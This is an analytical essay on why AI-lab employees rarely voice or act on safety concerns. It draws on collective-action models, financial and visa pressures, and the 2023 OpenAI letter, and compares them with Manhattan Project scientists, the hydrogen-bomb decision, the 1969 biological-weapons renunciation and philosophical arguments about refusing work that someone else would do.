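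The result depends on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people occasionally act too early or fail to act, with an average error rate of about 3%. The groups had 100 members and an average threshold of 25, with thresholds spread out so that the outcome was highly unpredictable. Only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation without errors, but all of them did within about 25 rounds when errors were allowed, because eventually someone acted early and brought participation up to the next person's threshold. Groups of 1,000 took about 10 rounds, while groups of 10 stayed unpredictable.

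A single missing person is therefore a poor explanation for years of silence at a company with thousands of employees. If most of them were nearly ready to speak, somebody would probably have prompted them to by accident. More likely, most have high thresholds or don't feel strongly. But the simulated people could change their minds without consequences, whereas a real employee's manager may remember an outburst for a long time. Real employees also see only the colleagues around them, so a large company may behave more like many small groups.

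### Shares, visas and confidentiality

An employee whose wealth is mostly in her employer's shares loses money if a slowdown lowers their price. If she is dismissed before she has earned all her shares, she loses the rest. For *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, Forlini (2026) spoke to two former OpenAI employees who had made about $10 million in a day from a $7 billion sale of staff shares. In the same month, Anthropic was reportedly planning to list on the stock market at a value of $2 trillion.

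Money can also free people to speak, because someone who has just sold $10 million of shares can afford to lose her job. If pay keeps staff quiet, they should be quietest in the months before a share sale or listing and most outspoken afterwards. Researchers could check this by comparing the dates of public criticism and share sales.

Foreign staff on work visas have more to lose if they are dismissed. An engineer on an H-1B, the main American work visa for specialists, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Many could probably find a new sponsor in time, because AI companies compete hard for such people. The risk doesn't keep everyone quiet. Christian Ryan of Anthropic commented on the 2026 statement by name and "as a foreign national".

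Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff a financial reason to stay silent. It asked them to promise never to criticise the company, and its exit documents let it threaten to take back shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After press reports, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause and released most former employees from it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

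Less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to VentureBeat, they asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism of risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and to allow open criticism as long as trade secrets are protected. They also wanted protection for staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The four signers then working at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. They had reason to be careful, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* placed the episode alongside earlier conflicts at Meta and at Google, which had fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

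California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars frontier AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The law helps an employee who finds that a model can help make a biological weapon, but it does little for one who thinks the whole field is moving too fast, because she has no specific danger to report.

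Confidentiality also keeps an AI researcher's reasons for worrying private. She can tell a journalist that she is frightened, but she usually can't say what an unreleased model did in last week's tests. Outsiders then hear the worry without the evidence and find it easier to dismiss.

### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff have shown they can act together when they want to. On 17 November 2023 the company's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back less than a week after his removal.

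The signers had a financial interest in their demand being met. OpenAI was preparing a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and a prolonged crisis would have put the sale at risk. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so the signers risked little by threatening to leave. A letter demanding slower development would have conflicted with their interests as shareholders, and no rival was offering to hire them all to work more slowly.

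The letter is also weak evidence of what each signer thought. Once 700 people had signed, fewer than 70 had not, and an employee who was glad to see Altman go would have had to explain why she hadn't signed to colleagues who were fighting for his return. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to remove Altman, signed too. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but his signature alone is not enough to show that he did. Kuran's model predicts that people will hide support for an unpopular decision just as they hide opposition to a popular one.

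### Fear and the 2026 statement

John Schulman hoped *Pacing the Frontier* would help to establish common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An OpenAI engineer may know that many people at Google are worried, but if she doubts they know that many people at OpenAI are worried too, she can't expect them to act on it.

Another group of employees, from Google and OpenAI, had used this reasoning five months earlier, in February 2026, when they urged their companies to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. They claimed that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, and Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quoted them as saying, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

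About half of the February letter's signers were anonymous when Engadget reported on it, compared with just under a quarter of the July statement's first-day signers. This is consistent with people hiding their names when signing is risky, since the February signers asked employers to refuse a powerful customer, while the July signers asked employers for nothing. However, nearly nine in ten of the February signers worked at Google, compared with only about a sixth of those on the July list, and Google's staff may simply be more cautious.

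As Kuran told Yascha Mounk in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, the first person to criticise a regime can't know whether anyone will follow. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement, removed much of that risk because it appeared with more than a thousand signatures already on it.

The Next Web reported on the day the statement appeared that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped shape its language. Signing was therefore weak evidence of dissent among staff at those two companies, although some presumably signed before they knew their employer would approve.

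The endorsements are also a rough test of how much fear had been holding people back. If fear had been the main obstacle, most staff at these companies should have signed once their employers approved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared signatures on the first evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed and about 3% of OpenAI's. Many of the others were not practitioners or had not yet heard of the statement, but the list grew only slowly over the next few days. Most who didn't sign were probably busy, indifferent or unconvinced.

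The comments also contain little sign of fear. If employees were hiding their strongest criticisms, the anonymous comments should be harsher than the signed ones, but they are, if anything, milder. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, signed a comment that called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google also signed a comment, expressing worry that the company was contributing to a dangerous race. However, people who write public comments are bolder than average, so the comments are weak evidence about those who kept quiet.

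The statement's wording may also have hidden opinions. Mowshowitz, who supported it, thought the organisers had deliberately chosen wording that people with very different fears could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, accused them of "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies, while many signers meant human extinction. The broad wording attracted more signers but revealed less about how strongly they felt.

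### Whether staying reveals a preference

Sceptics can argue more simply that what people do is better evidence of what they want than what they say. On this view, an engineer who says AI is advancing dangerously fast but keeps a job that pays several million dollars a year prefers the work and the pay to slower progress, and has no suppressed wish that needs explaining.

But she could only choose whether to stay while development continued, not how fast it went. Suppose that staying another year will earn her $3 million, and that her leaving has a one in 10,000 chance of delaying advanced AI by a year. To leave for that reason alone, she would have to value the delay at more than $30 billion. An engineer who would give up the whole $3 million for a guaranteed delay would still stay. Her staying does show that she doesn't think the work is so wrong that she must refuse it whatever the pay.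 At least one Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 apparently did think that.

The sceptics have a better argument from November 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together over the removal of Sam Altman as chief executive. The signers of the 2026 statement made no threat, though there were more of them and many were much richer. Perhaps they cared less about the pace of AI than OpenAI's staff had cared about Altman. But OpenAI's directors could bring Altman back by themselves, while no single company could have slowed its rivals, so a threat to quit would have been less useful in 2026 even if the signers had cared more.

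Pay can also change what people believe. Someone who has spent years earning shares in a fast-growing company may sincerely come to believe that speed is harmless. She would then vote against a delay even in a secret ballot.

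## Advice without authority: the atomic and hydrogen bombs

In July 1945, 150 scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, a branch of the Manhattan Project, voted by secret ballot on how the United States should use the atomic bomb. Only 15% wanted the armed forces to use it in whatever way was militarily most effective. The ballot seems to have changed nothing. Nobody had promised to follow the result, and the plans for bombing Japan were almost complete.

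### The power to stop a programme

Someone with authority over a programme can give orders that others will carry out, whereas an adviser can only try to persuade that person. The two roles look alike while everyone agrees, but if the adviser wants to stop and the decision-maker wants to continue, the programme continues.

In 1945 the decision to use the bomb belonged to President Harry Truman. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, advised him with the help of the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators. Four physicists advised the committee as its Scientific Panel. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, could not set national policy, but he insisted that the project's scientists send messages for the president through official channels, where he could delay them.

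The scientists also had the power to stop working, and one of them used it.

### Germany's missing bomb

Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an American mission to investigate German research, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. He later recalled telling an officer it was wonderful that the United States would not need to use its own, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

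Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, heard from the team's leader in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He asked to leave and departed on Christmas Eve. By his own account, written 40 years later, security officers let him go on condition that he not discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. His departure was unlikely to make others reconsider, because they did not know why he had left.

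Rotblat thought that most of those who stayed were curious to see whether the physics would work, or believed that the bomb would save American lives. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, also points to the pressure of the work. Near the end of his life, Richard Feynman said that in the rush to finish, he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

Some scientists didn't know that the race with Germany was over. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a committee of Chicago scientists under the chemist and physicist James Franck wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe. The war there ended more than five months after Goudsmit read the papers in Strasbourg. The committee also gave this fear as the compelling reason for building the weapon so fast.

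The officials in charge had a different reason to continue. Byers quotes a note by Groves of a conversation on 27 March 1945, in which he and the Under Secretary of War agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Groves added that flinching from using the bomb would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. In May 1943, a committee overseeing the project had already discussed dropping the first bomb on a concentration of Japanese ships. Until Germany's defeat, a physicist who wanted to deter Hitler and a general who expected to bomb Japan both wanted a bomb as soon as possible, so they could work together for two years without finding out that they disagreed.

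### The Franck Report and the panel's reply

Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory and sat on the Scientific Panel, told his senior staff about the Interim Committee in early June. According to Byers, Compton seems not to have told them that it was advising immediate use of the bomb. Franck's committee of seven, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, finished its report on 11 June, ten days after the Interim Committee made its recommendation.

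Franck and colleagues argued that America could not keep the bomb to itself. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They thought a larger stockpile would not make American cities safe, because a surprise attack would give the side that struck first a great advantage. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, which required trust, and a sudden attack on Japan would destroy that trust. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after giving Japan an ultimatum.

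If no agreement was possible, they expected the first explosion the world heard about to start an arms race, so they thought the United States should hide the weapon for as long as it could and increase its lead. They therefore advised against a surprise attack either way, but their advice to demonstrate the bomb depended on optimism about an agreement.

Franck and colleagues also objected to who was deciding, writing that the decision "should not be left to military tacticians alone". A military censor later changed the wording to refer to considerations of military tactics, which removed this objection.

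Compton sent the report to Stimson's office on 12 June with a covering letter. Byers thinks he meant the letter to blunt the report's effect. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents, gives a kinder description, saying that the letter raised doubts but urged Stimson to study the report. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, criticises Compton for presenting the report as a call to outlaw any use of the bomb in war and leaving out the conditions under which its signers would have accepted an attack. If Kirstein is right, a reader who relied on the letter would have rejected a more extreme proposal than Franck's.

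The panel, whose other two members were Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied four days later. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) reported that scientific opinion was "not unanimous", ranging from support for a purely technical demonstration to support for the attack most likely to bring surrender. The panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but it wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it.

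Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb’s power*, point out that the panel had changed the purpose of the demonstration. Franck wanted to show the bomb to the allies so that they would agree to control it after the war, while the panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. An explosion on a barren island could fail to make Japan surrender and still persuade the allies to agree to controls. The panel did mention the fear that using the bomb would harm later negotiations, but it sided with scientists who thought that military use would improve the prospects for peace.

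There were also practical objections to a demonstration. Von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, where the fireball would have peaked after about a second and a half and faded to a tenth of its peak brightness by about eight seconds. Few officials would have been looking, and no damage would have remained to convince the rest. But a bomb dropped on forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have flattened trees over an area three kilometres across, and they think this could possibly have had as much effect on Japan's leaders as the attacks on two distant cities. Stimson feared that a demonstration might fail, according to an official history published by the U.S. Army (1957), and the United States would have only two bombs by August.

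The four physicists ended their advice by denying any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. Oppenheimer later said that they "didn't know beans about the military situation". Yet they had just given a firm answer on whether to destroy a city, which was mostly a political and military problem. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its position on 21 June, now with the backing of four of the country's most distinguished physicists.

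Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, could not change the policy either, even though he sat on the committee. On 27 June he wrote that the United States ought to give Japan a preliminary warning.

### What became of the petition

Szilard had less access than Bard, so he gathered signatures. In his first petition, dated 3 July 1945, he asked the president not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. According to a note to Szilard in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, 59 people at Chicago signed this version, but he rewrote it to attract more support. In the version of 17 July, which had 70 signatures including his own, he accepted that America might eventually use the bomb, but asked Truman not to do so unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Kirstein argues that the first version also left room for a later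 attack, so the two differed more in tone than in substance.

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project had another laboratory, 18 scientists signed a variant of the petition that asked for a clear warning about a new weapon. Two others, George Parker and D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition in favour of using the bomb and accused Szilard of endangering security. Military authorities then stopped the petition from circulating there, saying it implied that the project had a usable bomb.

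Szilard's petition never circulated at Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Teller had planned to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. Oppenheimer had signed the panel's advice to the Secretary of War only weeks before. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes Teller as saying later that he was ashamed to have let Oppenheimer talk him out of it.

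Secrecy reduced the number of possible signers. Groves let each worker know only what the job required, so many did not know they were making a bomb and could not have an opinion about its use. At Chicago the Army ordered scientists to discuss such matters only in twos and threes, though they held seminars anyway. John Simpson, a young physicist there, recalled not knowing that senior colleagues such as Franck and Szilard were already studying the same questions. Scientists who disagreed with the policy could not take their case to newspapers or most of Congress, so they had to appeal to the people whose plans they wanted to change.

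Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it through Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to Stimson then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Groves had also been looking for grounds to act against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about a meeting with Szilard, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, a document published by the researcher Gene Dannen.

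Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers of Szilard's petition into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. A commentary on the petition infers that the lists were used for retaliation, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers kept working on weapons, because many could not get a security clearance and others did not want to continue.

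The delay probably did not decide the outcome. Szilard later said that by July he no longer expected to dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities, and wanted scientists on record as opposing it on moral grounds. If Truman had read the petition on 18 July, he would have weighed 70 signatures from one laboratory against the Interim Committee's unanimous recommendation of 1 June and the advice of four famous physicists.

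### The Chicago poll

Compton also wanted to know how many of his staff agreed with Szilard. At his request, Farrington Daniels asked section chiefs to show five options to some of the members of their groups. The voters put the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels reported these results:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way most effective in bringing prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
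| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapons as secret as possible and refrain from using them in this war | 3 | 2% |

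JF Ptak Science Books (2008) shows how people could read these figures in opposite ways. The first three options, which all allow military use at some stage, received 87% of the votes. Options 2 and 3, which put a demonstration first, received 72%. The 108 people who chose option 2 or 3 are counted in both totals. They wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender, but would have accepted full use if that failed, so both supporters and opponents of the bombing could claim them.

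Compton took the poll as support for using the bomb. When Washington asked for his view on 23 July, he replied, "My vote is with the majority", and explained that the bomb should be used, though no more drastically than surrender required. No single option had a majority. The Army's official history instead says that about two thirds favoured a preliminary demonstration. It also implies that the Scientific Panel received the results before giving its advice, but the panel reported in mid-June and the poll took place in July. Some later accounts claim more than the figures support. *On July 4, 1945*, an article on an anti-war site, says that more than 80% of the scientists favoured only a demonstration. Options 2, 3 and 4 total 83%, but only the 11% who chose option 4 wanted a demonstration and no military use.

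One problem was that the most popular option was ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean exploding a bomb over an empty stretch of coast, or dropping one on a naval base and waiting for Japan's government to respond. Someone who read it the second way could even regard Hiroshima as the demonstration, though the second bomb fell only three days later. No option on the ballot included the petition's main request, which was to publish surrender terms first.

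Section chiefs chose whom to poll, so the sample was not random, and about two thirds of the eligible academic staff voted. But even with a perfect sample, officials could still have chosen which options to add together.

### Advice that came after the plans

Military planners began preparing to use the bomb before the scientists gave their views. By the end of 1944 they had selected possible targets in Japan and were training a bomber squadron, and in February 1945 they chose the Pacific island of Tinian as its base. Groves told Truman in April that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". On 1 June the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb without warning. The Franck Report, the petition and the poll all came later. According to Malloy's *Four Days in May* (2009), the nearest thing to a presidential order went out on 25 July, two days after Compton gave Washington his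 opinion.

Burr summarises a dispute among historians over how much Truman had left to decide. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb should be used, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one "not to override previous plans". If Norris is right, the bombing would go ahead unless Truman intervened, as the scientists needed him to.

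The Chicago scientists' task was harder because they gave their advice late, but earlier advice had also failed. In 1944, before any bomb was close to ready, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider sharing knowledge of the bomb with other countries, including the Soviet Union, to prepare for international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea, and in September they both signed a note against it. That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned Stimson of a global arms race and recommended international inspection. So Franck's main argument had reached the top of the government nine months before he wrote it down.

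### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

Four years later, scientific advisers had a formal role and gave their advice before the president decided. Congress had created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the weapons programme, with a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers. But the law that created the commission let it make bombs only at the president's express direction, so Truman still had the final say.

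In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the "Super", a hydrogen bomb. It would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The commission asked its advisers whether to go ahead. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting at the end of October, and all eight members present recommended against an all-out effort.

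The advisers had technical reasons for opposing the Super. Nobody knew how to make it work, and the existing design might need large amounts of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen. Reactors that made tritium would make less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. But the advisers opposed the project even though they thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

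Their main objection was that the weapon had no natural limit to its size and would be useful mostly for destroying large populations. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the United States should never produce it, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built one and used it, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted an American pledge not to build it to come with an invitation to other countries to pledge the same. The six were willing for the United States to hold back alone.

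The ninth member, Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should not make it.

The five commissioners were divided as well. The chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed a crash programme, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the commission. Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean were in favour. So the president's weapons advisers and most of the commission that would have to carry out the programme opposed it, but neither vote was binding.

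Supporters of the Super looked for allies elsewhere. Teller had wanted to build it since the war, and Ernest Lawrence, a member of the 1945 panel, went to Washington in October with his colleague Luis Alvarez to argue for it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, strongly supported them. Strauss wrote directly to Truman. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the government that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Because the lobbyists included eminent practitioners, Truman could approve the programme without appearing to reject scientific advice.

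Truman asked a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb. Acheson reportedly could not see how America would persuade a hostile rival to disarm by setting an example. On 31 January 1950 the three took their recommendation to Truman at the White House, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings. By Lilienthal's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, said the United States had no choice.

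Truman's question shows that the part of the advice that mattered to him was whether America would be safe if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee had accepted that the Soviets might succeed, but argued that America would be safe enough anyway. To go ahead, Truman needed to reject only that judgement, and some generals and physicists were willing to tell him it was wrong.

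Secrecy again limited who could take part in the debate. The public first heard of the hydrogen bomb in November 1949, when a senator mentioned it on television, but the advisers' reasons stayed classified. Four days after Truman announced his decision, twelve physicists, among them Hans Bethe, publicly asked the government to promise never to use the bomb first.

### A design that worked

For a year after the decision, the programme went badly. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that the existing design would need far more tritium than Teller had hoped, and might not burn even then. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found another approach. They would set off an ordinary atomic bomb at one end of a casing and use its radiation to compress a separate package of fusion fuel at the other end, which would make the fuel burn much more efficiently.

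When Oppenheimer saw the new design in June 1951, he supported developing it. He explained the change at the 1954 hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance. He said the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing" that arguably made little technical sense, so it had been possible to argue that the country should not want the weapon even if it could have it. By 1951 the design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Bethe had turned down Teller's invitation to work on the Super in 1949, but he now spent several months at Los Alamos helping to build it, partly because he thought Soviet physicists could make the same discovery as Teller and Ulam.

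Bethe's reason suggests that at least some of the converts hated the weapon as much as before, but thought a workable design made it more dangerous for the United States to refuse alone. While the Super looked impractical, an American refusal seemed to risk little, because the Soviet Union would be struggling with the same problem. The conversions could also be read as a sign that the moral objection was never very deep, since the new design was no less suited to killing civilians, but that reading fits these converts less well.

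Oppenheimer also kept trying to slow development. In 1952 he chaired a panel of State Department consultants that suggested postponing the first full test of a hydrogen bomb and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test such weapons. Each country could have detected a large test by the other, so the agreement would not have needed inspectors. The US government tested the bomb on schedule, on 1 November 1952. It exploded with the force of about ten million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

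The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage bomb three years later. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that if the United States had followed the 1949 advice, it would at worst have had its bomb a little after the Soviet Union, and its large atomic arsenal would have protected it in the meantime. If he was right, the advisers had judged the military risk better than the officials who overruled them. But York made this argument knowing how quickly each side had progressed.

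### Biological weapons in 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the military to plan the disposal of its stocks and limited research to defence. Scientists had advised the government to give up these weapons, and this time it followed their advice.

The conditions that had hampered the advisers of 1945 and 1949 were weaker in 1969. Much of the programme was secret, but people debated it in public. Newspapers and Congress had been asking questions since March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an Army nerve gas test site in Utah. The advice also came in time. Nixon's government ordered a full review of chemical and biological weapons in May 1969, and the president's science advisers contributed to it before the decision was made. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sent papers to Henry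 Kissinger, the national security adviser, whom he knew from Harvard.

But the experts and officials did not all agree. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some ability to wage biological war, while Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, favoured giving it up. Nixon was as free to choose between his advisers as Truman had been.

He had much less to lose. Germs act slowly, and wind can carry them the wrong way, so a commander could not count on them in battle. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Meselson argued that it had no interest in showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Military trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons might work over large areas, so their value was low mainly because they would add little to a nuclear arsenal.

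The pressure to end the biological weapons programme came mainly from outsiders such as Meselson, not from the practitioners who made the weapons at the Army laboratory at Fort Detrick. The case shows that a government will sometimes take scientists' advice to stop a programme, but it is little evidence of whether the programme's own staff can stop it.

When advice and military interest favour the same decision, the outcome doesn't show which mattered more. The rest of Nixon's policy is better evidence. In 1967 about 5,000 scientists had petitioned his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, to stop using chemical weapons against people and crops in Vietnam. American forces there were still using tear gas and herbicides in 1969, and commanders valued them. Nixon exempted both weapons from the new restrictions and kept the stockpile of lethal chemical weapons as a deterrent.

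## Refusing the work and being replaced

Practitioners who can't stop a programme can still refuse to work on it, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left Los Alamos in December 1944. His former colleagues tested the first atomic bomb seven months later. Many people who dislike where their work is heading stay because they think someone else would do the job anyway. They are often right, but the replacement may start late or work less well, which can slow the technology slightly, or care less about safety, which can make it more dangerous. Other people may also notice why the first person left.

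### The argument step by step

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in 1975 in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job if he refused. His full argument is:

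1. If I refuse this job, someone else will take it.
2. That person will do the same work, just as well and just as soon.
3. My refusal will have no other important effects.
4. So the outcome will be the same whether or not I refuse.
5. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
6. So it is not wrong for me to take the job.

People who say that someone else will take the job are making a prediction, and they don't always check it. After Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen replies in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that an extra seller can lower prices, which lets an oppressive regime buy more weapons. Similarly, each extra engineer willing to work on advanced AI makes such engineers slightly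 easier to hire, so a company may end up with more of them. Christensen also thinks that an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence acts wrongly in one sense, even if the sale turns out to change nothing.

Glover largely accepted that consequences decide such cases, so he looked for consequences the scientist had overlooked. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere. If he refused on principle, some colleagues might think less of weapons work, whereas if he took the job, the candidate he beat would only complain about the shortage of posts. Refusing would also let him campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover admitted these effects might not justify refusal for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers.

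Glover called side effects that reinforce themselves "spirals". Votes for a small party make it look more likely to win, which attracts more votes. Each open critic makes it safer for the next one to speak, and resignations can spread in much the same way. People usually can't predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

One of the weaker replies to the scientist is the familiar question "What if everyone did that?" It seems to work because there would be no chemical weapons if every scientist refused to make them. But the philosopher David Lyons argued that the question has to include everything relevant about the scientist's situation. If everyone took such a job only when an equally good candidate would otherwise take it, the result would be the same as if they all refused, as the scientist said.

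People also excuse themselves by saying their contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every plate, no bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet the whole village goes hungry. He concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, if 100 engineers together make a dangerous model arrive 100 days sooner, each is responsible for one of those days. This rebuts the excuse that one engineer's contribution is too small to matter, but not the excuse that her replacement would speed up the model just as much.

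Other philosophers deny that only outcomes matter. Bernard Williams described George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If George refuses, someone more zealous will take the job and make more weapons. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. Glover objected that people who refuse on these grounds may leave others to suffer the consequences. Williams's view can justify a resignation that changes nothing, but it gives no reason to expect the technology to slow down.

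### What one refusal changes

The effect of refusing work is the difference between what happens with the replacement and what would have happened without the refusal. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) applies this comparison to a charity doctor who would save ten lives a week. If the next-best candidate would save nine, the doctor saves only one additional life a week by taking the job. Likewise, refusing harmful work prevents only the harm that the replacement would not have done.

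Suppose a team of 50 equally productive engineers needs 52 weeks to finish a model, and one of them resigns at the start. The company takes eight weeks to fill her job. The new engineer works at half speed for 12 weeks, and at 90% of her speed for the remaining 32. The team loses

8 + (12 × 0.5) + (32 × 0.1) = 17.2 weeks of one engineer's work

With 50 people sharing the work, this delays the model by about 2.4 days, compared with about a week if nobody had replaced her. Her replacement therefore cancels about two thirds of the delay.

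If she leaves publicly, others may follow. If each departure leads to r more on average, and r is less than 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

When r is 0.5, two people leave and the delay is about five days; when r is 0.8, five leave and the delay is about 12 days. If r is 1 or more, people keep leaving until the company has no one left who might be persuaded. A small change in how strongly people influence one another can therefore affect the delay more than any one engineer's skill.

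But perhaps she used to persuade her managers to spend an extra week on safety tests before each release, and her replacement won't. Her departure then adds 2.4 days of delay but removes seven days of testing, so the model comes out nearly five days sooner.

The delay to a company also differs from the delay to the whole field. When an engineer leaves AI, the field still has one fewer engineer if her replacement comes from a rival AI company, which then has a vacancy of its own, but not if the replacement comes from another industry, such as banking. She may also join another AI company, which only changes who benefits from her work. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and the company they started in 2021 became one of OpenAI's strongest rivals.

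### Who remains

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Exit means leaving it, and voice means staying and trying to change it. A credible threat to leave makes voice more effective, but someone who has left can no longer make that threat. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most may leave first. If the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the state school loses its most determined critics.

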